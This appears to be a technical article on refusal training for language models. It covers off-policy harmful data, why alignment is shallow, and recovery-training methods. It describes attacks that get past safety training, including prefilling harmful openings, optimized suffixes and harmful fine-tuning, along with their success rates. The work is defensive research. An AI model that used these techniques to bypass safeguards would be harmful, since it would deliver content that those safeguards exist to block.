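# Off-policy violation data in refusal training and how well the refusals generalize

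## What refusal training is and where its harmful examples come from

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with a burglary. It comes after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and usually runs alongside the training that makes the model useful as an assistant. Much of the data consists of refusals for the model to imitate, but some consists of harmful answers that people or other models wrote and that the model in training would hardly ever write itself. These answers are called off-policy violation data. "Violation" means that they break the rules, and "off-policy" is a term from reinforcement learning for data that comes from a source other than the model in training.

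### Tokens, policies and losses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and whatever part of the reply already exists, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the step until the reply $y$ is complete. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

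$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T, \qquad \text{where } p_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $T$ the number of tokens in the reply, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $p_t$ the probability the model gave to $y_t$. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the reply so far as a state and the next token as an action. On this view, the model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

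The plainest way to change a policy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with target replies and adjust the weights so that the targets become more probable. Training lowers a quantity called the loss. In the notation above, the loss that Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use for safety training is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\big(\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_T\big)$$

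The loss for a target reply is the negative sum of the log probabilities that the model assigned to each correct next token, and training averages this loss over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, while a token with probability one in a thousand adds about 6.9. The dataset contains ordinary instructions paired with answers and harmful requests paired with refusals. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which making about 5% of the dataset refusals was often enough for the model to reply safely to roughly 95% of harmful prompts.

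SFT of this kind needs only a harmful request $x$ and a refusal $r$. Developers add a harmful response $h$ when they also want to show the model what to avoid, and most methods for doing this use the triplet of $x$, $h$ and $r$.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on replies that the model writes during training. People compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the policy then trains to earn a high reward $R$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

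$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last term keeps the policy close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before this phase, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is zero when the distributions are identical. Researchers also compute it token by token to see where in a reply two models differ.

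Rafailov and colleagues' own contribution, direct preference optimization (DPO), removes the separate reward model and the sampling during training. It works on stored pairs, one response preferred and one rejected. In safety training the preferred response can be a refusal and the rejected one harmful, as *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes, so with the triplet filled in the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,r,h)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

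Each fraction shows how much more or less probable a response, either the refusal or the harmful one, is under the model in training than under the reference. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1. At the start both fractions equal 1, so the difference is 0 and the loss is about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful response, the loss drops to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. Each update raises the probability of $r$ and lowers that of $h$, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks more wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

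In DPO, $h$ is a negative, a response whose probability the objective lowers. Developers also use $h$ as context by placing its first words or sentences at the start of the model's reply and training the model to continue with a refusal. These recovery examples are meant to teach the model to stop after starting a harmful reply. Elsewhere, $h$ is only a labeled example for training a separate scoring model. In Anthropic's study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), people provoked an assistant and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and the resulting pairs trained a model to score responses for harmlessness. The policy can then be trained on those scores without $h$ in its own training data.

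### How researchers test refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test attempts in which the model gives a harmful response. Another model nearly always judges the responses, and papers use different criteria for harm, so two models with the same ASR in different papers can behave rather differently. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o grade each response from 1 to 5 and counts only the 5s, whereas *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts every response that the safety classifier Llama-Guard flags.

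Three collections of harmful requests recur:

- HEx-PHI has 330 instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories, which follow the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI according to *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026).
- AdvBench has 520 instructions, some by people and some by a Vicuna model without safety training. It is a weak test on its own: *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports fine-tuned models that behaved safely on AdvBench and still answered other harmful requests.
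- *HarmBench* (2024) standardises the comparison of attacks and defences. Its first release covered 18 attack methods and 33 models.

Many tests go beyond the plain request. One such test, prefilling, fixes the opening of the model's reply and lets the model continue from there. It matters a great deal for violation data. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do it, and in 2024 Anthropic offered it to Claude users as a way to steer replies, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

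A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all of these tests, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Lu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process. The best-known test set is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones; it concluded that models react too strongly to certain words. Over-refusal is easy to cause. When Lu and colleagues added 1,000 refusals to 20,000 ordinary training examples, two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to refuse over 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rates on harmless lookalikes also rose above 20%.

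### Who writes the harmful responses

A model that refuses well rarely produces $h$. Qi and colleagues tested two models that were current in early 2024 on the HEx-PHI requests, before and after alignment. Llama-2-7B answered harmfully in 68.6% of cases before alignment and 0% after, and Gemma-7B in 85.4% before and 2.1% after. The rate still varies between models. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), each model writes its own safety data under an instruction that steers it towards refusal, and a classifier discards unsafe replies. On harmful prompts, the classifier discarded 0.16% of the replies from Qwen3-8B, but 12.86% of those from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Both figures would presumably be higher without the steering. At Qwen3-8B's rate, a developer would have to sample about 625,000 replies to get 1,000 harmful ones.

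Harmful examples take much less work to get from a source other than the model being trained. Qi and colleagues, for example, got harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most researchers start from a public dataset, and three of these are used often.

The oldest dataset is HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from a model. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but warned that it was "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". About 42,000 of these comparisons came from a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if its prompt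 always contained examples of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue. Another 2,000 came from a version that generated several replies and kept those that a preference model scored highest. None came from models trained with RLHF. Each label only compares two replies, so the one marked as more harmful may not be harmful in itself. Anthropic's researchers also agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

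In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a safety label for each individual answer. They took opening questions from Anthropic's red-team conversations and had Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model with weak safeguards, answer each one several times. Crowdworkers then labeled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. In the larger release, 55% of the 333,963 annotated pairs are labeled unsafe. Annotators agreed on that label 82% of the time, but they agreed on which of two answers was more harmful only 61% of the time.

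To get varied answers, the team had sampled Alpaca at a temperature of 1.5, which makes improbable tokens much more likely than usual. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which describes the successor dataset, reports that such settings could produce garbled and meaningless responses, and that a new procedure cut garbled or unclear content by 32% compared with BeaverTails. So some of the harmful responses in a standard dataset are text that no competent model, even one willing to give harmful answers, would produce under normal settings. PKU-SafeRLHF has 265,000 question-answer pairs. Its answers come from three small Llama models that the team had fine-tuned on the public Alpaca instructions, and a 70-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote many of the prompts. The team chose these models over chat models and larger ones to keep the training data transparent and limit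 the computing required, and did not list whether a chat model would have refused among its reasons.

Researchers still use these datasets to train models newer than the ones that generated the data. In 2025, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned newer Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 50,000 PKU-SafeRLHF samples before comparing sources of preference pairs. In that experiment, pairs from several models led to worse safety than pairs from the trained model alone. In 2026, Lu and colleagues took their harmful prompts from HH-RLHF but used GPT-4o to write the refusals.

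Large developers can make fresh data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA did so for a December 2025 model, using five open-source models to generate candidate responses. NVIDIA got the harmful responses either by using jailbreak templates or by making plain requests and taking the answers that a moderation classifier flagged. It then randomly picked one pair of responses per prompt to train a reward model. For harmless prompts, the company used needless refusals as the rejected responses so that the reward model would also learn to penalize over-refusal.

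### What makes data off-policy

Zhao and colleagues define off-policy learning as learning from any responses that do not come from the current policy. This definition covers several situations, which can go wrong in different ways.

Most obviously, a response is off-policy when another model or a person wrote it. Besides being harmful, an answer by Alpaca-7B differs from what a 2026 model would write in vocabulary, length, layout and competence. A model trained on the contrast between such an answer and a polished refusal might learn any of those differences. Preference models, which judge responses, may also misjudge text from an unfamiliar source. Bai and colleagues trained theirs only on text from language models, and found that the models strongly preferred a subtly false account of US elections to an honest admission of ignorance. They suggest a possible explanation is that people had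 written both responses.

A model's own responses can also become off-policy as it trains. If developers sample them once and train on the stored copies, the data fits the model exactly at the first update and a little less after each later one. Fu and colleagues count *ThinkSafe* as off-policy for this reason, and argue that fixed responses still leave the tokens that determine whether the model refuses or complies only loosely controlled. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) uses "on-policy" for fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on responses collected from GPT-4.1 beforehand, which is off-policy under the stricter definition. When a paper reports a benefit from on-policy data, it therefore helps to check whether the model kept sampling during training or only supplied the dataset.

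The remaining situation depends on the state from which the model writes, regardless of who wrote the words. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the policy reaches a given prefix with non-negligible probability. Probabilities multiply along a reply, so if each of the first three tokens of a harmful opening has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the model will begin that way once in a million replies. A developer can force the opening and let the model continue freely. The current model then generates the continuation, but from a state it would practically never have reached unaided. Recovery examples are off-policy in this sense by design.

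The central difficulty with violation data comes from a limit of on-policy learning. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) states that on-policy learning can only reinforce behaviour the model already generates, and the same holds for punishment. Qi and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to open every reply to a harmful request with a refusal will hardly ever sample a harmful opening, so RLHF has almost nothing to penalise there. They see this as one cause of shallow alignment, in which safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A prefilled reply, a cleverly worded prompt or an unlucky random sample can still get the model past those tokens, to a point where it has had little training.

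Pre-written harmful responses let a model practice turning back after a harmful opening, but the model didn't write those openings itself. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a student model trained on another model's stored outputs may, in use, produce prefixes that the stored data underrepresents, and behave unreliably after them. In refusal training, this means a model may learn to turn back from the clumsy opening that Alpaca-7B wrote in 2023, but continue from the fluent one that it would write itself once an attack had got it started.

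## Why ordinary refusal training mostly changes the first words

The main evidence for shallow alignment comes from Qi and colleagues, who in 2024 compared aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Both models are old, but later attempts to explain why refusals fail still start from these measurements.

### Measuring how deep alignment goes

The aligned models opened nearly all their refusals with the same few words. On the HEx-PHI requests, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of the replies from Gemma's chat version began with "I am unable". To measure the effect of these words alone, Qi and colleagues tested the base models, which had no safety training. They started each reply with a refusal phrase and let the model write the rest. The share of harmful replies from base Llama-2 fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending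 on the phrase. "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best. Base Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%.

The base models could already continue a refusal once it had begun. They presumably learned this from ordinary text, where someone who opens with "I cannot" rarely goes on to help. This gives safety training a shortcut, because making a refusal opening likely is nearly enough to produce a refusal.

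Qi and colleagues checked whether the aligned models had taken the shortcut by running each one and its base model over the same harmful answers and computing the KL divergence between their next-token predictions at every position. The predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later. Once the reply contained some harmful text, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would.

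The attack results are consistent with this explanation. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, and in 57.0% when 40 tokens were. Varying the sampling settings, without prefilling, produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the requests, because a randomly sampled response sometimes doesn't open with a refusal.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and the model's predictions changed most at the first tokens. In a similar attack, a constraint that mainly kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's held the success rate to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. This is probably the study's strongest evidence, because the experiment intervened on the opening and left later positions almost free to change.

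Newer open models still have this problem. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a KL divergence of about 1.8 at the first positions of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and about 0.5 later. Their prefilling test succeeded 23.0% of the time against Llama-2-7B-Chat, but 90.1% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 96.1% against Qwen3-8B.

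Shallowness is a matter of degree, though. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, took three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters without their built-in refusals, trained them with DPO, and measured how much the training lowered the log probability of each token in 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100 the average drop was 3.3, which makes a token about 27 times less likely. When they ordered the training pairs from easy to hard and updated the reference model between stages, the drop grew to 9.0. Prefilling succeeded in 34% to 60% of attempts against the ordinary DPO models and in 15% to 29% against the models trained in stages. So ordinary DPO does make later unsafe tokens less likely, but evidently not by enough to reliably block prefilling. This may be partly because the measure covers only the exact words of the stored responses, and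 a model can give the same help in other words.

Some models from late 2026 show a different pattern. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that their KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout the reply for safety prompts and low for general ones. This is encouraging, but KL divergence measures any difference in how the models write, including differences that come from learning a new style of reasoning.

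*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow. It trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it replies. The trained model's divergence from an unaligned version spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. The training also made the reply itself more resistant, but much of its safety still depends on a few tokens.

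### How a rare response can remain likely one token later

The arithmetic of a reply explains how a model can pass ordinary tests in this state. Split a harmful response $h$ to the request $x$ into its first token $h_1$ and everything after it:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose that before safety training, the model opens with a compliant word 70% of the time, and 90% of those replies turn out to be harmful. The chance of a harmful reply is then 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If training cuts the chance of a compliant opening to 0.001 but doesn't change how the model continues after one, the chance of a harmful reply falls to 0.0009. A test with 330 requests would then produce about 0.3 harmful replies on average, so most runs would find none. But anyone who can force the model to open with a compliant word would still get a harmful answer 90% of the time.

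| | First token | Rest, given the first token | Harmful reply to a plain request | Harmful reply after prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| Shallow alignment | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| Deeper alignment | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

The two aligned models in this example are practically impossible to tell apart on plain requests, and the difference between them shows up only in tests that get past the first token.

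The training loss can also fail to distinguish a model that changed only its first token from one that changed throughout the response. DPO lowers the log probability of the whole rejected response, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Cutting the first token's probability from 0.7 to 0.001 lowers that sum by about 6.6. Lowering the log probabilities of 66 tokens by 0.1 each would change the loss by the same amount, although the second model would be much harder to push into a harmful answer.

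### Why later positions get so little practice

Qi and colleagues give one reason for each main kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates responses that people wrote, and people who refuse do so from the start. Someone asked for a burglary guide wouldn't naturally write the first step and then decline to continue. The data therefore contains no refusals that follow a harmful opening unless developers construct recovery examples.

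In reinforcement learning, the model rarely samples the harmful openings that training would have to penalize. If the first factor is 0.001 and the model samples eight responses each time a prompt comes up, a harmful opening appears about once in every 125 visits to that prompt. As training lowers the first factor further, it leaves fewer of the samples that could correct the second factor. The KL penalty in the RLHF objective doesn't help, because it also averages over the model's own samples.

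Reinforcement learning researchers call this an exploration problem. Qi and colleagues mention the connection in a footnote but leave a formal treatment to later work. Predictions at later positions can still change without direct practice, because the same weights produce the predictions at every position. The measurements above suggest that little of this change occurred in the models they studied.

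### Why the learning signal fades along a reply

Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because DPO does train the model on later positions through rejected responses that contain harmful text from beginning to end. Another possible explanation is that the signal distinguishing preferred from rejected responses is often in the early tokens. Qi, Qiu and colleagues reached this conclusion in *Shallow Preference Signals* after training reward models and DPO models on preference datasets truncated at various points.

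Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, look for the cause in how language models continue text. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean that, far enough into a text, the base model predicts each next token with near certainty. Formally, for every text in a dataset and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. They assume that this holds for the refusals and the harmful responses used in safety training.

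Near-certainty weakens learning because of how a model turns scores into probabilities. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts the weights along the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to small changes in them. If the target token has probability $p$, the derivative of its loss with respect to its own logit has size $1-p$:

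- At $p = 0.001$, as for a refusal word that the base model would rarely open with, the size is 0.999.
- At $p = 0.99$, as for a word near the end of a set phrase, it is 0.01.

The same factor applies when DPO pushes a harmful token down. A token in the middle of a harmful answer, where the model is confident, therefore hardly responds at first. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound. They collect the derivatives of all token probabilities with respect to all logits in a matrix $A_t$ and show that, after position $t_c$,

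$$\|A_t\|_F^2 < 2\epsilon$$

where the left side is the sum of the squared entries. If the logits themselves respond to the weights with a strength of at most $C$, then the next-token probabilities respond with a strength below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.

Their theorem extends this from the first update to a run of $K$ updates, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It says that predictions after $t_c$ end up within a chosen tolerance $\delta$ of the base model's. Besides near-certainty, it assumes upper limits on the strength $C$, on the curvature of the late predictions (a constant $B$) and on the size of the loss gradient (a constant $G$). It also requires a small learning rate $\eta$:

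$$\eta \le \frac{\sqrt{\epsilon+\delta}-\sqrt{\epsilon}}{\alpha K G}, \qquad \alpha = \max\left\{\frac{C}{\sqrt{2}}, \sqrt{\frac{B}{2}}\right\}$$

The theorem depends heavily on this last condition. The weights can move at most $\eta K G$ over the whole run, so the theorem limits their total movement in advance. It also assumes that such a small movement is enough to teach the refusal opening. The theorem therefore shows only that if training succeeds at the start of the reply within that limit, predictions later in the reply stay close to what they were.

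The assumption of near-certainty is less realistic. Lyu and colleagues tested it on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful response, using the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions, as the account predicts, but leveled off around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound on $A_t$ is 1, which every softmax distribution satisfies. The simple factor $1-p$ is 0.5, which is smaller than at the opening but far from negligible.

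Lyu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and describe a "soft" version of the property. They argue that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many different words could continue the same thought. If so, much of the remaining gradient may teach the model to prefer one wording over another and have little to do with whether it refuses. This reading of the data seems plausible to me, but the theorem does not cover it.

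Their account also implies that harmful text could begin in the middle of a reply as well as at its start, and they based a training method on that idea.

Bach and colleagues had offered a different explanation in November 2025, which they call incomplete learning. They argue that later tokens get a weaker training signal because of their position. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term. Gradients for late tokens also pass through longer chains of context, which dilutes them.

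According to Lyu and colleagues, an improbable token late in a reply should produce a large gradient, but Bach and colleagues' account implies that its late position should still weaken that gradient. Recovery examples contain such a token, and Qi and colleagues found that training on 256 harmful requests with these examples changed Llama-2-7B-Chat's predictions well into the reply. This favors the confidence explanation, or at least means that any weakening caused by position is small enough to overcome.

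Bach and colleagues try to locate incomplete learning by counting "base-favored" tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The count is hard to interpret because probabilities sum to 1, so any two models that differ must have some such tokens. It was also highest at the start of the reply, where alignment had changed the model the most.

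Their decoding experiment is more informative. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This reduced the success rate of a four-token prefill against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. Since exaggerating the difference between the models restored safe behavior, safety training had apparently affected later positions too, but too weakly to change the reply by itself.

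*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) gives a third account, specific to RLHF. It proves that the gradient concentrates on the positions where harm is decided and vanishes beyond them. Intuitively, if the first 20 tokens already determine that a reply counts as harmful, no choice at position 50 can change its score, so training doesn't favor one token there over another. By the same logic, if the judge gave higher scores to replies that began harmfully but later returned to refusal, later tokens would still affect the score. The model would still have to sample a harmful opening before it could learn from those scores.

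### Stock refusals as a narrow response mode

Repetitive wording makes refusals more fragile. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared the first five words of replies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of replies to harmless prompts but more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3's replies to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". The paper calls this an outlier mode, a narrow group of responses that are unlikely under the base model and barely depend on the user's request.

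Fixed responses are easy to learn. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to answer harmful prompts with a fixed refusal, and in another, with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The model reproduced either one almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even on harmful prompts it had not trained on. It never matched safe responses written for each prompt as closely, but that difference means little because varied text is harder to match exactly. The similar results for the refusal and the unrelated sentence are better evidence that a model can learn to produce a stock refusal without learning anything about why a particular request is harmful.

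Gradient sizes support the same conclusion. On a batch of four harmful prompts, the gradient in the model's output layer had size 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string, and 7.3 for safe responses written for each prompt. Large gradients are associated with text to which the model assigns low probability, and the fixed refusal's gradient was about as large as the arbitrary string's.

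Later training also easily weakens stock refusals. Zhang and colleagues trained base models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, and then on 10,000 harmless prompts alone. When Llama-3-8B had learned stock refusals, its rate of harmful replies on AdvBench rose from 41.9% to 79.8% during the second stage. When it had learned to explain what was wrong with each request, the rate rose from 35.1% to 60.6%. Training on school mathematics instead cut the refusal rate from 60.6% to 16.2% for the model with stock refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the model with explanations.

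The explanatory targets slowed the loss of safety but fell far short of preventing it. They were also much longer than stock refusals, and the experiments do not separate the effect of length from the effects of varied wording and closer attention to the request. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict the loss from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the original model. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset, but only 0.28 across all of them, so improbable wording is at most part of the reason for the loss.

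## Training a model to recover from a harmful opening

Developers can use supervised training or reinforcement learning to give a model practice it otherwise lacks in recovering from harmful openings. In supervised training, they supply both the opening and a refusal for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, they supply only the opening, and the model writes several continuations and is rewarded for the ones that recover.

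### Supplying both the opening and the refusal

Qi and colleagues tried the supervised version in 2024 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They built each recovery example from a triplet of a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$. Training picks a number $k$, keeps the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response (written $h_{\le k}$), and asks the model for the refusal straight after them:

$$\max_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim\mathcal{P}_k}\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

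The first term makes the refusal more probable after the harmful opening. The opening serves only as context, so this term does not train the model to write it. The second term covers harmless instructions $x'$ from the public Alpaca dataset. Their target replies $y'$ came from the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, so this term preserves the model's ordinary behavior. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2.

The safety set $D_H$ had only 256 triplets, with requests taken mostly from the red-team conversations that Anthropic published in 2022. Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests generated the harmful responses. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was drawn uniformly from 1 to 100. Training made ten passes over the triplets in batches of 16, for a total of 160 updates. The model was therefore trained on about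 1,280 harmful openings, or roughly 13 of each length.

In the resulting texts, a reply might begin to describe the first step of a burglary, break off mid-sentence and continue with "I cannot fulfill your request." Qi and colleagues call such text "not even coherent in natural language". They infer that human labelers are unlikely to write it for supervised training and that developers are unlikely to get it by sampling from models. The examples are thus off-policy in two ways, because the aligned model would hardly ever write the harmful opening and, after writing it, would hardly ever turn back so abruptly. Qi and colleagues consider this useful because the examples cover outlier cases that ordinary safety data misses.

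Most of the learning probably happens at the token where the reply switches from complying to refusing, because the first word of a refusal is very improbable there and the rest is easy to predict once the refusal has begun. Any probability that this first word gains has to come from other continuations, including the harmful one.

The attack success rate fell on every test:

| Test | Before | After |
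|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

An optimized suffix is a string that a search algorithm adds to the request to make a compliant opening likely. Qi and colleagues ran the search ten times against each model and averaged the three most successful runs, so these figures are close to the worst case. The model lost little general quality. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

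A jailbroken Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the training openings and a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the test openings, so memorizing one model's phrasing can't explain the result. The two sets are still rather alike, because the same kind of fine-tuning attack made both models comply, and the test openings, at 5 to 40 tokens, are well within the range of lengths covered in training. The prefilling results therefore show that recovery generalizes to another model's wording, but not whether it generalizes to openings of a different kind or length.

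The experiment also lacks a control that would isolate the effect of the harmful openings. Meta's alignment data wasn't public, so Qi and colleagues trained an already aligned model further and compared it with the original model. Half of the new safety examples were plain refusals, but no comparison model was trained with only plain refusals as its safety examples. Some of the improvement, especially against suffixes, could come from the additional refusal training alone.

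Some of the protection survived later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose to 55.2% for the model trained to recover and 88.9% for the original model. After fine-tuning on a harmless summarization dataset, the rates were 2.1% and 23.4%. But the gap on the summarization dataset depends heavily on the training settings. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, the original model's rate reached only 3.8%.

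### A chance to refuse at every token

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) worked on the same problem at about the same time in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*. They called it refusal position bias, the tendency of models to refuse at the start of a reply or not at all. In replies to 800 attack prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct began a refusal within the first five tokens 478 times and later than that only twice. The model therefore has to decide from the request alone, even when an attack has disguised its purpose. If the purpose becomes clear halfway through the answer, the model has not been trained to stop.

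Their method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), adds a second loss to the recovery example:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{<k})\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\log\pi_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid x,h_{<t})\Big]$$

The first term is close to Qi and colleagues' version, except that the cut can fall anywhere in the harmful response. The second, called reinforced transition optimization (RTO), raises the probability of "sorry" as the next word at every position in the harmful response. A 200-token response therefore trains the model to switch to a refusal at 200 positions, while an ordinary recovery example trains it to do so at one. This adds little computation, since a single pass through the network produces the predictions for all positions. Again, the model is not trained to produce the harmful tokens.

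Yuan and colleagues took 3,000 harmful requests from BeaverTails and generated safe responses with GPT-3.5 Turbo. To generate harmful responses, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 330 malicious question-answer pairs and had it answer the same requests. GPT-3.5 then improved the grammar, varied the vocabulary and removed any safety warnings. The harmful responses therefore combine two models' writing and are far from anything the trained models would produce on their own. The team mixed these examples with 60,000 ordinary instructions and trained base versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Mistral (7B and 8×7B). Training the 70B model took about 100 GPU hours.

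The comparison models received ordinary safety training on 6,000 examples, twice as many as DeRTa used, because each DeRTa example contains two responses. People then judged the models' answers to up to 200 harmful questions under each of six attacks. DeRTa cut the average attack success rate from 70.6% to 8.8% for Llama-3-70B and from 77.1% to 12.6% for Mistral 8×7B, while average scores on three helpfulness tests changed by half a point or less. When training started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3-70B, DeRTa cut the rate from 34.9% to 2.2%, but average helpfulness fell from 89.3 to 87.0.

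An ablation on Llama-3-70B separates the two losses:

| Training | Request disguised as code completion | Request recast as text to continue | Average of all six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 86.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% |
| With harmful openings | 88.0% | 25.0% | 47.3% |
| With RTO | 28.0% | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| With both | 21.5% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The second row comes close to the control missing from Qi and colleagues' experiment. Adding harmful openings to ordinary refusal training helped somewhat, most of all against attacks that got the model to continue an existing text. It didn't help against requests disguised as code. Most of DeRTa's advantage came from RTO.

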